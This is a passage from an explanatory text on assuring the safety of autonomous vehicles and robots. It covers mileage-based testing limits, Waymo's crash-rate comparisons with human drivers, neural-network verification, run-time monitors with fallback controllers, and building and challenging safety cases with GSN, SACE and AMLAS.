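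These distances assume that no events occur. With one event, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n. A vehicle whose true rate is below the limit can also fail the test. If its true rate is one injury crash per 2 million km, half the limit in the first row, it has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million km without one. At a tenth of the limit, its chance is 74%.

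Proving a small improvement takes far longer. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 150 million km and driverless vehicles cause 20% fewer. The driverless vehicles would have to drive about 10 billion km for an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that they are safer at all, and the delivery fleet would need 2,000 years to cover that distance.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the original argument in 1993, about life-critical software that may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. That is ten times as long as the level D target for a braking computer, which is already too long to test. They also rejected the popular approach of running several separately written programs and assuming that they fail independently, because tests cannot confirm that assumption for failures so rare.

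In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. They calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Bloomfield and colleagues quote this passage in support of simulation.

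The formula assumes that the crash rate is constant and that crashes are independent, but a faulty update could cause several crashes in one day. The test driving must also resemble later use, so a summer of testing is weak evidence about safety in November. Someone must record every crash, although a vehicle with nobody on board may not detect that it has brushed against a bicycle. The maker must also decide in advance what it will count. If it restarts the count after every crash and reports its longest stretch without one, the bound is invalid.

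The software must also stay the same, which is the hardest condition to meet. The fleet updates its software every six weeks, so if one version has no injury crashes, that rules out only rates above about five per million km. With monthly updates, each version would drive 0.42 million km, and the same result would rule out only rates above about seven per million km.

Evidence from earlier versions still counts where the behaviour is unchanged. If the maker changes the lock on the parcel compartment, it can show fairly easily that the driving is unaffected, because engineers can feed thousands of recorded scenes to both versions and confirm that they drive identically. If the maker retrains a detector, the engineers will probably find differences and have to judge whether each one matters.

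Some analysts would count part of the distance driven by earlier versions. Suppose earlier versions drove 20 million km without an injury crash, and the maker counts one tenth of that distance. This adds 2 million km to the new version's 0.42 million and lowers the upper bound from seven to about 1.2 injury crashes per million km. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the choice of one tenth, which someone has to justify from what changed in the software.

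Frequent warning signs provide evidence sooner. The delivery vehicles brake late about four times a month. If a new version braked late five times as often, it would do so about 21 times in its first month, and the engineers could notice within days. They would still have to check that late braking leads to collisions as often as before.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published a much longer record of driverless driving than any other American company. The results it announced in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles (437 million km) driven with no human driver on board up to the end of June. The driving took place in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with those of human drivers in the same areas.

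| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The published figures imply about 183 crashes with an injury, compared with about 1,024 predicted by the benchmark, and about three with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 predicted. The intervals in the table are calculated from these counts on the assumption that the benchmark is exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

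The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, about 92% fewer than the 93 expected from the benchmark, and nine that injured a cyclist, about 86% fewer than the 65 expected. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48%.

Waymo's researchers derive the human benchmark from police reports and state estimates of distance driven. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crash rates differ within a city, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. For the broadest injury measure, they increase the human figure using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

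A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because every Waymo vehicle in a collision adds one to the company's count. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it is.

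### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo employees wrote most of the studies behind these figures. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) listed company addresses in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* and acknowledged systematic uncertainty in the benchmarks for minor crashes. Journals have peer-reviewed the method, and anyone can download the crash data, but Liu told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis.

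In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, released an independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of them to the police. This excluded the many minor crashes that companies had to report but ordinary drivers would not. Waymo had 64 of the remaining crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with a known injury, its rate was 81% lower.

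The judgements were subjective, but two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they counted doubtful cases against Waymo. They had to rely on the company for its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that American companies have no duty to report mileage and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the other companies' crash rates, and Waymo's record is no evidence that another company's robotaxis are safe.

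*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. If a driverless fleet avoids one type especially well, that type makes up a smaller share of its crashes. This method can check the pattern Waymo reports, in which crashes fall particularly sharply at junctions, but not the overall crash rate.

The human crash rate used as a benchmark depends heavily on which streets are chosen. For San Francisco, Waymo gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives extra weight to dense districts, while Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's approach seems fairer to a fleet that works mainly in busy districts, but it makes the result depend on a statistical model.

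Waymo's rate across all its cities, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is 55% below the 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. This comparison is deliberately unfavourable to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries of a kind that human drivers often leave unreported. Disputes about reporting and road matching could therefore shrink the reduction considerably, but are unlikely to eliminate it.

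Some differences remain with any benchmark. Waymo's figures do not adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage lack that detail. They also cover slower roads than people use overall. Gizmodo notes that Waymo got permission to drive on freeways around three of its cities only in November 2025, whereas about a quarter of human driving is on freeways. The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, so it is fair for city streets but provides no evidence about driving at 110 km/h.

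Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California mileage without passengers, when there is nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in their sample were empty, and that crashes involving the empty ones were less likely to cause injury. This explains part of Waymo's lower injury rate. But crashes in which the vehicle's own airbags deployed were also 95% rarer for Waymo than for human drivers, and empty cars can't explain that difference because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

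Waymo compares its cars with the average driver rather than a careful one. If careful drivers crash a third less often than average, an 82% reduction in crashes against the average driver becomes about 73% against careful drivers. The comparison with professional drivers is more contentious. Impact NYC, a New York organisation, claimed that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but significantly more crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026) rejects the claim. Waymo counts only about three such serious crashes in its entire record, so any comparison rests on very few events.

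Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, because a bad update could make the vehicles dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group different versions of a safety technology, and that it evaluates each new release separately before using it.

Koopman is right that the combined record cannot show that the latest version is safe, but a serious decline would become apparent much sooner in a large fleet than in a small one. Over 2 million miles a week, a version no better than the human benchmark would have seven or eight injury crashes, compared with one or two at Waymo's average rate. The company could detect that difference within weeks. It would need other evidence to find dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused a crash, such as passing stopped school buses.

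### Injuries and deaths

Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles, with the help of their remote staff, have been in far fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers on city streets. The evidence for particular groups, such as cyclists, has also improved. In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo had three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, and the interval for its crash rate ran from 62% below that of human drivers to almost four times as high. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles, show a statistically significant reduction for cyclists.

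The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. Its total of 437 million km is close to the 450 million km in the table for the delivery fleet, but the table's figure assumes no deaths. By September 2025, after 204 million km (127 million miles), Waymo vehicles had been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, and someone in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider.

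Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's record is worse than the average American driver's when measured in miles per death. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objects that this compares crashes involving a Waymo with deaths per mile across all vehicles. Several vehicles can be involved in one death, so the calculation makes Waymo look worse. The table shows how the result changes with the method.

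| Method | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo, against deaths per mile for people | One per 64 million miles | One per 80 million miles |
| Involvement in fatal crashes, for both | One per 64 million miles | One per 56 million miles |
| Each death divided among the vehicles involved, for Waymo | One per 270 million miles | One per 80 million miles |

The first method is wrong because it mixes two units. The others are consistent, but two events are too few for any of them to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than the human rate. The 95% interval for Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes runs from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, or from three times the human rate to one-ninth of it. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

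The Argument infers from the injury and airbag figures that Waymo's death rate is probably lower too. This is a reasonable inference, because a vehicle that rarely hits anyone hard is less likely to kill someone. It would fail if driverless vehicles had rare but unusually severe crashes. Liu suggests this could happen if passengers neglect their seat belts because they believe a robotaxi is safe. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, five of the 33 occupied Waymo vehicles had at least one person unbelted.

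## Proving properties mathematically and monitoring them in operation

Formal verification can cover the cases that even 30,000 simulated tests leave untested. Engineers write a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and a property, which is an exact statement of what must always hold. A program then tries to prove that the property holds in every case the model allows. It may instead find a counterexample, which is a specific case that breaks the property, or run out of time if the problem is too large.

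### Model checking

The robot arm at the delivery depot stands behind a gate and must never move while the gate is open. Suppose the first controller starts the arm only when the gate is closed, and orders it to stop if the gate opens. A model checker, a program that explores every state the model can reach, finds a two-step counterexample in which the arm starts and a worker then opens the gate while the arm is still moving.

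The engineers add a lock that engages only when the gate is closed. The arm can start only when the lock is engaged, and the lock can release only when the arm is still. The gate, lock and arm have two states each, which makes eight combinations, but the system can reach only four.

| State | Gate | Lock | Arm | Possible next events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed | Off | Still | Gate opens (to 2) or lock engages (to 3) |
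| 2 | Open | Off | Still | Gate closes (to 1) |
| 3 | Closed | On | Still | Arm starts (to 4) or lock releases (to 1) |
| 4 | Closed | On | Moving | Arm stops (to 3) |

None of the four states has an open gate and a moving arm, so the rule holds however long the system runs and in whatever order the events occur. But the proof holds only if the last column is complete. If a worn lock can let the gate open in state 4, the arm can injure someone even though the proof contains no mistake. If the engineers added that event to the model, the checker would immediately report a counterexample.

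Each extra on/off signal doubles the number of possible combinations of signal values, so 30 signals give more than a billion. Engineers keep models manageable by leaving out details, such as a robot arm's exact position, and then have to show that the omissions don't matter.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, applied model checking to a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store. They used one tool to check its control logic and another, PRISM, to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. Researchers have also checked the decision rules of Care-O-bot, a domestic robot in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 research workshop, includes it among 11 case studies. The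 researchers could translate Care-O-bot's rules into a model fairly directly because people had written them, but a learned component has no such rules to translate.

### Neural-network verification

A neural network is still a mathematical function, however, and a verifier can calculate limits on its output. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

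ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged. Suppose the property to be proved is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method tracks only the range of each value. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both terms to equal 1 at once, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

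An exact method splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is below x₂, the first term is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. So y never exceeds 1, and the property holds. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the verifier would have found a counterexample at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

Splitting gets expensive because every ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Modern verifiers therefore try to get tighter bounds before they split. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

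y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, so the verifier gets the exact limit without splitting any cases. In larger networks, such bounds are usually still somewhat loose, so the verifier splits the undecided cases and calculates new bounds for each part.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Until 2017, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example a single layer of 10 to 20 ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The networks were an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. One property they proved is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Reluplex extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It lets some ReLUs have wrong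 values while it searches for a solution, corrects them one by one, and splits into cases only when it has to.

The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 round of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, three tools each settled all 186 checks on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table gives some of its results. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

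| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice follows a given rule over a range of positions and speeds | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 checks |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when limited changes affect one, several or all pixels | 18 proofs in 18 checks |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | The label stays the same when the camera moves very slightly | 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples in 100 checks |
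| Traffic-sign recognition with simplified weights | 0.9–1.8 million | The label stays the same when pixels change slightly | No proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 checks |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | The label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 proofs in 200 checks |

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the design behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Difficulty also depends on the property being verified. A property that covers only slight changes to a few pixels is easier to verify, because most ReLUs stay on the same side of zero and need no splitting.

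Many of these properties are very narrow. Some of the camera movements in the indoor test are about a hundredth of a millimetre, which the delivery van travels in a millionth of a second at 40 km/h. The benchmark closest to pedestrian detection used a simplified object detector and images only 52 pixels wide. In 66 of 72 checks, the winner proved that the detector would still find the object with at least one of its boxes after small changes to the image.

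Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. One network for sorting small photographs into ten classes labelled 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct label. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled only 57.2% correctly. A pedestrian detector trained this way might gain proofs about small disturbances but miss more pedestrians in ordinary images.

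An assessor must also check whether the verifier is reliable. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and eight of the 13 tools lost points for wrong answers. The winner had one penalty. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track, although its developers built it in two months, largely with Anthropic's Claude Code. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its 200 proofs need confirmation.

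Many verifiers also treat arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, and two computers can round differently. A property proved by a very small margin may therefore fail in the vehicle. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check, which would catch many software errors in the verifiers.

### From correct advice to safe flight

The aircraft properties concern a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, combined the same prototype networks with a model of how the aircraft move. They made generous assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

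The researchers started from every possible near-collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. They worked backwards to see whether a safe starting position could lead there. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. The search usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and replaying it without the rounding confirmed that the original networks failed too. In one case, a faster aircraft approached from behind, and the system turned its own aircraft back into the intruder's path.

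Random simulation was much less effective at finding such failures. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged about 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same height, and 0.07 when their heights differed at first and then converged. The simulations also missed the failures at more extreme speeds.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the aircraft using the system flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. When they used the original networks, they found a near-collision at 964 feet per second, just below the proved range.

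### Run-time monitors and fallback controllers

If engineers can't prove that a complex controller is safe, they can pair it with a simpler fallback controller that they trust. The complex controller drives while a run-time monitor repeatedly checks whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe. The fallback takes over when it is about to lose that ability. The engineers then have to prove only that the monitor and the fallback work, so the complex controller can be a neural network of any size.

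For the delivery van, the fallback could be full braking, which stops it from 40 km/h in 14.4 metres. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the van can travel another 1.1 metres between checks. The switching rule is therefore to brake if the nearest obstacle ahead is 15.5 metres away or less. If a pedestrian ahead is stationary and the measurements are correct, the van always stops in time, regardless of the driving software's output.

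Suppose the distance sensor misses the pedestrian and measures the distance to a lorry 30 metres away. The monitor compares 30 with 15.5 and lets the van continue. If the sensor then detects the pedestrian only at 8 metres, the van brakes at once but hits them at about 34 km/h. The monitor has applied its rule correctly, so a proof of the rule would not have revealed the problem.

Engineers can allow for a small measurement error by adding it to the threshold, but no margin helps when the sensor misses a person. They could add a second sensor and have the system brake if either one detects an obstacle. That would catch more pedestrians but also add false alarms. If each sensor caused one unnecessary emergency stop per 1,000 km, the fleet would make about 10,000 of them a year.

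The rule also depends on the condition of the brakes and the road. If a wet surface limits braking to 4 m/s² instead of 7 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 21 metres, and the van could reach the pedestrian at up to 26 km/h. The monitor could use the lower figure whenever it rains, provided it receives a reliable signal that the road is wet.

The nuclear inspection robot has a monitor with two radiation thresholds. Above the first, the robot slows down and continues its patrol. Above the second, it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both modes it ignores its operator's commands, so that nobody can override the protection. Stopping is simple to verify, but it leaves the robot in the radiation that triggered the stop, and the retrieval team has to recover it from there.

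A drone can't stop so easily. Farrell and colleagues also describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. If it loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land without hitting the walls or a person. This fallback itself requires difficult autonomous flying, so engineers can't simply treat it as the trusted part.

Monitors can also reveal problems that earlier checks missed. Researchers studying a robotic arm meant to grasp space debris wrote 20 requirements, proved some properties of the software and monitored others while it ran. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers introduced deliberately. The experiments also showed that requirements that seemed adequate in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

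Other researchers monitored the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse. A simulator can supply that distance exactly, but a monitor in a real warehouse would have to rely on a measurement, which could be wrong, as in the van. Farrell and colleagues describe a design for nuclear sites in which the safety system is physically separate from the controller, but a fault in a sensor that both rely on could still make the safety system fail.

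### Properties that nobody can state exactly

Every proof covers a model and a stated property, and for the robot arm both are easy to check against reality. An engineer can look at the gate and see whether it is open or closed. "Detect every pedestrian" is harder to check, because no exact rule defines a pedestrian. Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define. They also describe a system that mistakes a person pictured on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. If a rule counted every human figure as a pedestrian, the van would brake for pictures like this one.

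Verifiers therefore work with substitutes, such as the requirement that small pixel changes not alter a label. This requirement is exact, but it covers only images very close to ones the engineers already have. It also treats all mistakes as equal, although Farrell and colleagues note that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph limit.

A verifier can cover more varied images if a second neural network generates them. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, five numbers control a generated picture of a car ahead, one for its distance and four for other variations. The verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates the distance correctly for every picture within a given range of those numbers. In 21 checks, the winning verifier proved eight cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers infinitely many pictures, but only ones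 the generator can produce, which may not include a car with a mattress on its roof.

A more practical approach is to divide the claim into parts. Farrell and colleagues describe methods in which each component has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions, and engineers verify each component with whatever technique suits it. The van's maker could prove that the van stops in time if its sensors report every person ahead within 20 metres, with an error of at most half a metre, then use road and track tests to estimate how often that assumption fails. If pedestrians step out in front of the fleet 1,200 times a year and the assumption fails in one case in 1,000, the proof will not cover about one case a year.

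## Building and challenging the safety case

The maker of the delivery fleet now has track tests, simulations, road records and perhaps a proof. Each covers only part of what the maker has to show, so the safety case connects them. It contains claims, statements that could turn out false, such as "the vehicle passes parked vans at no more than 30 km/h". Evidence, such as speed logs, supports each claim, and an argument explains why that evidence is good enough. The context specifies what the claims refer to, including the vehicle, the software version and the streets. An assumption is anything the maker relies on without having shown it.

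This structure goes back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed practical arguments in the 1950s. Hawkins (2025) explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that most safety arguments are inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the conclusion probable but not certain. Toulmin's scheme therefore includes a qualifier, which states how strong the conclusion is, and rebuttals, which are circumstances that would make it false.

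British high-hazard industries developed safety cases in response to disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The concept is older than Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha, to which NCC Group (2026) credits it. The former offshore regulator Peter Wilkinson (Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*) points to a requirement in Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965. But Cullen's report did lead to the rule that offshore operators must submit a safety case to the regulator.

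Many safety cases were hard to follow. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes cases whose writers left context and assumptions unstated, so that anyone making a change had to do "detective work". Kelly (2003) presented Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as a remedy. It draws the argument as a tree, with claims in rectangles, the strategies for supporting them in parallelograms and evidence in circles. GSN is now the most common notation, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it. A diagram makes gaps easier to see, but a neat diagram can still contain a bad argument.

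### A case for the hidden pedestrian

For the pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, the maker's top claim might be that the vehicle stops before reaching them if they are at least 12 metres ahead, with fewer than one failure in 5,000 such encounters. The context is one named version of the software, driving in the delivery district by day and night, in rain but not in snow. The maker then splits the top claim into three.

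| Claim | Evidence | Assumption left open |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits: the vehicle passes parked vans at no more than 30 km/h and does not drive in snow | Speed logs from 10,000 passes, and tests of the snow detection | The software recognises every parked van |
| Perception: the vehicle starts braking within half a second of the pedestrian's appearance | 3,000 recorded encounters, none with a late reaction | The people in the recordings resemble those in the district |
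| Braking: the vehicle slows at 7 m/s² or more | 50 emergency stops on a track | Tyres, load and road surface are no worse than on the track |

The stopping-distance formula links these claims to the top one. If all three hold, the vehicle stops in 9.1 metres and has 2.9 metres to spare.

The table omits the engineers' qualifications and the accuracy of the speed logger. Hawkins recommends putting such matters in separate confidence arguments, each attached to the claim or evidence it concerns. The main argument then covers only what plays a direct part in causing or preventing the harm. A third kind of argument, the operational argument, covers what people must keep doing after release. In this example, it would have to show that the depot replaces worn tyres.

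### SACE, stage by stage

A maker starting from scratch could follow *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). The guidance adds the work that autonomy requires to an ordinary safety process. It has 31 activities in eight stages, and developers finish each stage by filling in a template for one part of the safety argument.

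1. **Operating context.** Developers state what the vehicle does by itself, the conditions it works in and the scenarios it will meet. The level of detail matters. A description that mentions only "people" hides the difference between adults and children, and one that mentions only "walls" hides the glass ones that a laser scanner may miss.
2. **Hazardous scenarios.** For each decision the vehicle makes, developers compare what is really there, what the software believes is there and what the vehicle could do. They write down each dangerous combination in a fixed form, such as "the vehicle is passing a parked van, a pedestrian steps out, and the vehicle keeps its speed". The form omits the software's belief, because a wrong belief is only one possible cause. The vehicle could detect the pedestrian and still choose the wrong action.
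3. **Safe operating concept.** Developers set requirements for the vehicle as a whole, such as stopping in time, before they set any for the brakes. They can also define a reduced set of operating conditions, for instance a lower top speed after a long-range sensor fails.
4. **Safety requirements.** They divide these requirements among subsystems and then components. At every level they have to explain why the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the broader ones.
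5. **Design.** They record and justify the main design decisions, including run-time monitors and backups that differ from the original.
6. **Hazardous failures.** A design can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous as well. Engineers search for such behaviour with prompt words. "Part of" might suggest that the software detects only a pedestrian's legs, and "erroneous but credible" that it reports a position that is plausible but wrong.
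7. **Operation outside the intended conditions.** Developers show that the vehicle recognises the limits of its operating conditions, crosses them safely and has a plan for keeping the risk low beyond them. Handing control to a person is often a poor plan. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steer steadily again, and a van at 30 km/h covers nearly 300 metres in that time.
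8. **Verification.** Developers choose tests, proofs or both, explain why these are sufficient, and log what they did and found. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises this stage.

If stage 6 turns up a new failure, the developers go back to an earlier stage and change the requirements or the design.

SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, although that is the most disputed part of the exercise. It covers only work before release, and only one vehicle at a time, so a maker could complete all eight stages without asking what happens when a power cut stops 100 vehicles at once.

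### AMLAS for the pedestrian detector

SACE stops at the requirements for individual components. For a component that uses machine learning, it refers developers to Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which the York group published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages and, like SACE, produces a piece of the safety argument at each stage.

The fleet's engineers would first define the detector's role in the vehicle and the safety requirement it inherits. Next they would turn "start braking within half a second" into something measurable, such as the share of pedestrians the detector must find within five video frames, including at dusk and in rain. In the third stage they would specify the data and check that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. If 2% of the people in the district use wheelchairs or walking frames and the training images contain none, the data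 are incomplete.

In the fourth stage, developers train the model, justify their choice of model and test it themselves. In the fifth, they check it against data kept away from the people who trained it, so that nobody can tune it to pass. In the last stage, they put the detector into the vehicle and check that it still works with the real camera, computer and timing.

The second stage is the weak point because it replaces the real requirement with a measurable one. If the measurable requirement doesn't account for the man behind the mattress, the vehicle may hit him even if the rest of the process goes perfectly.

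### How a reviewer attacks the case

A challenge can rebut a claim or undercut it. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of a van passing a parked lorry at 38 km/h. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence does not establish the claim, though the claim may still be true. A reviewer of the hidden-pedestrian case could find both kinds.

**Missing hazards.** The vehicle slows down only for parked vans, but people also step out from behind skips, hedges and bus shelters. A sudden stop could also cause a cyclist to hit the back of the vehicle. Records of similar products can help identify omissions. In Hawkins' worked example, the hazard list for an insulin pump contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, but experience with earlier pumps shows that patients can also be allergic to the material.

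The maker's evidence does not support the top claim, that the failure rate is below one in 5,000 encounters. The maker recorded 3,000 encounters without a late reaction. By the 3/n rule for event-free tests, this excludes only failure rates above one in 1,000. The maker would need 15,000 encounters without a failure to support the claim.

The braking evidence has a worse defect, because the track was dry and the context includes rain. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs

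8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² / (2 × 4) = 12.8 metres

to stop from 30 km/h. It would hit a pedestrian 12 metres ahead at about 9 km/h. So the top claim is false in the rain, even if all 50 track stops went well. The maker can repair the case by limiting the speed beside parked vans to 28 km/h on wet roads, which brings the stopping distance down to about 11.5 metres.

**Dependence between items.** The claims about speed and perception both rely on the same camera. Low sun could hide the parked van, so that the vehicle does not slow down, and then hide the pedestrian. Even if the vehicle detected the pedestrian on time, it would still be travelling at 40 km/h and could not stop within 12 metres.

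Safety engineers call a fact that would undermine the safety argument a defeater. The reviewer asks what single fact would be enough to defeat the top claim, then looks for it. For example, if the maker retrained the detector after recording the 3,000 encounters, those recordings are evidence about an earlier version of the software.

Hawkins lists five ways to answer a challenge, and the right one depends on what is wrong. The maker can show that the challenge is mistaken. It can change the vehicle or the argument, as with the lower speed in rain. It can add a confidence argument, for example about who checked the image labels, or an operational argument, for example about tyre maintenance. Or it can monitor the vehicles for the fact that would defeat the claim. A maker may need several of these answers, because checking beforehand cannot show that a hazard list is complete.

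### What ten likely claims add up to

Even after a thorough review, some doubt about each claim remains, and the doubts accumulate. Suppose a case depends on ten claims, each 95% likely to be true, and that all ten must be true for the argument to work. If they are independent, the probability that all of them hold is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If an assessor accepts every claim separately, each on quite good evidence, the whole argument therefore has only a 60% chance of being sound. For 95% confidence in the whole argument, each claim would have to be about 99.5% likely. A vehicle can be safe even if part of the argument for it is wrong, so these figures do not mean that the vehicle has a 40% chance of being unsafe.

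The calculation also depends heavily on whether the claims are independent. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the labels in the maker's image data are badly wrong, which would make all ten claims false, and that each claim otherwise has a 1% chance of being false for a separate reason. Each claim is still about 95% likely, but the probability that all ten hold is now 0.96 × 0.99¹⁰, or 87%. This is higher than it would be if the claims were independent, because they tend to fail together.

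The same shared cause makes backups more likely to fail together. Suppose two of those claims concern separate detectors, either of which would be enough to save the pedestrian. If the claims were independent, the probability that both are false would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. With the shared labels it is about 4%, or 16 times as high. Multiplying the figures without checking for common causes can therefore give an estimate that is too pessimistic for a chain of claims and far too optimistic for a pair of safeguards. If nobody knows how the ten claims are related, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

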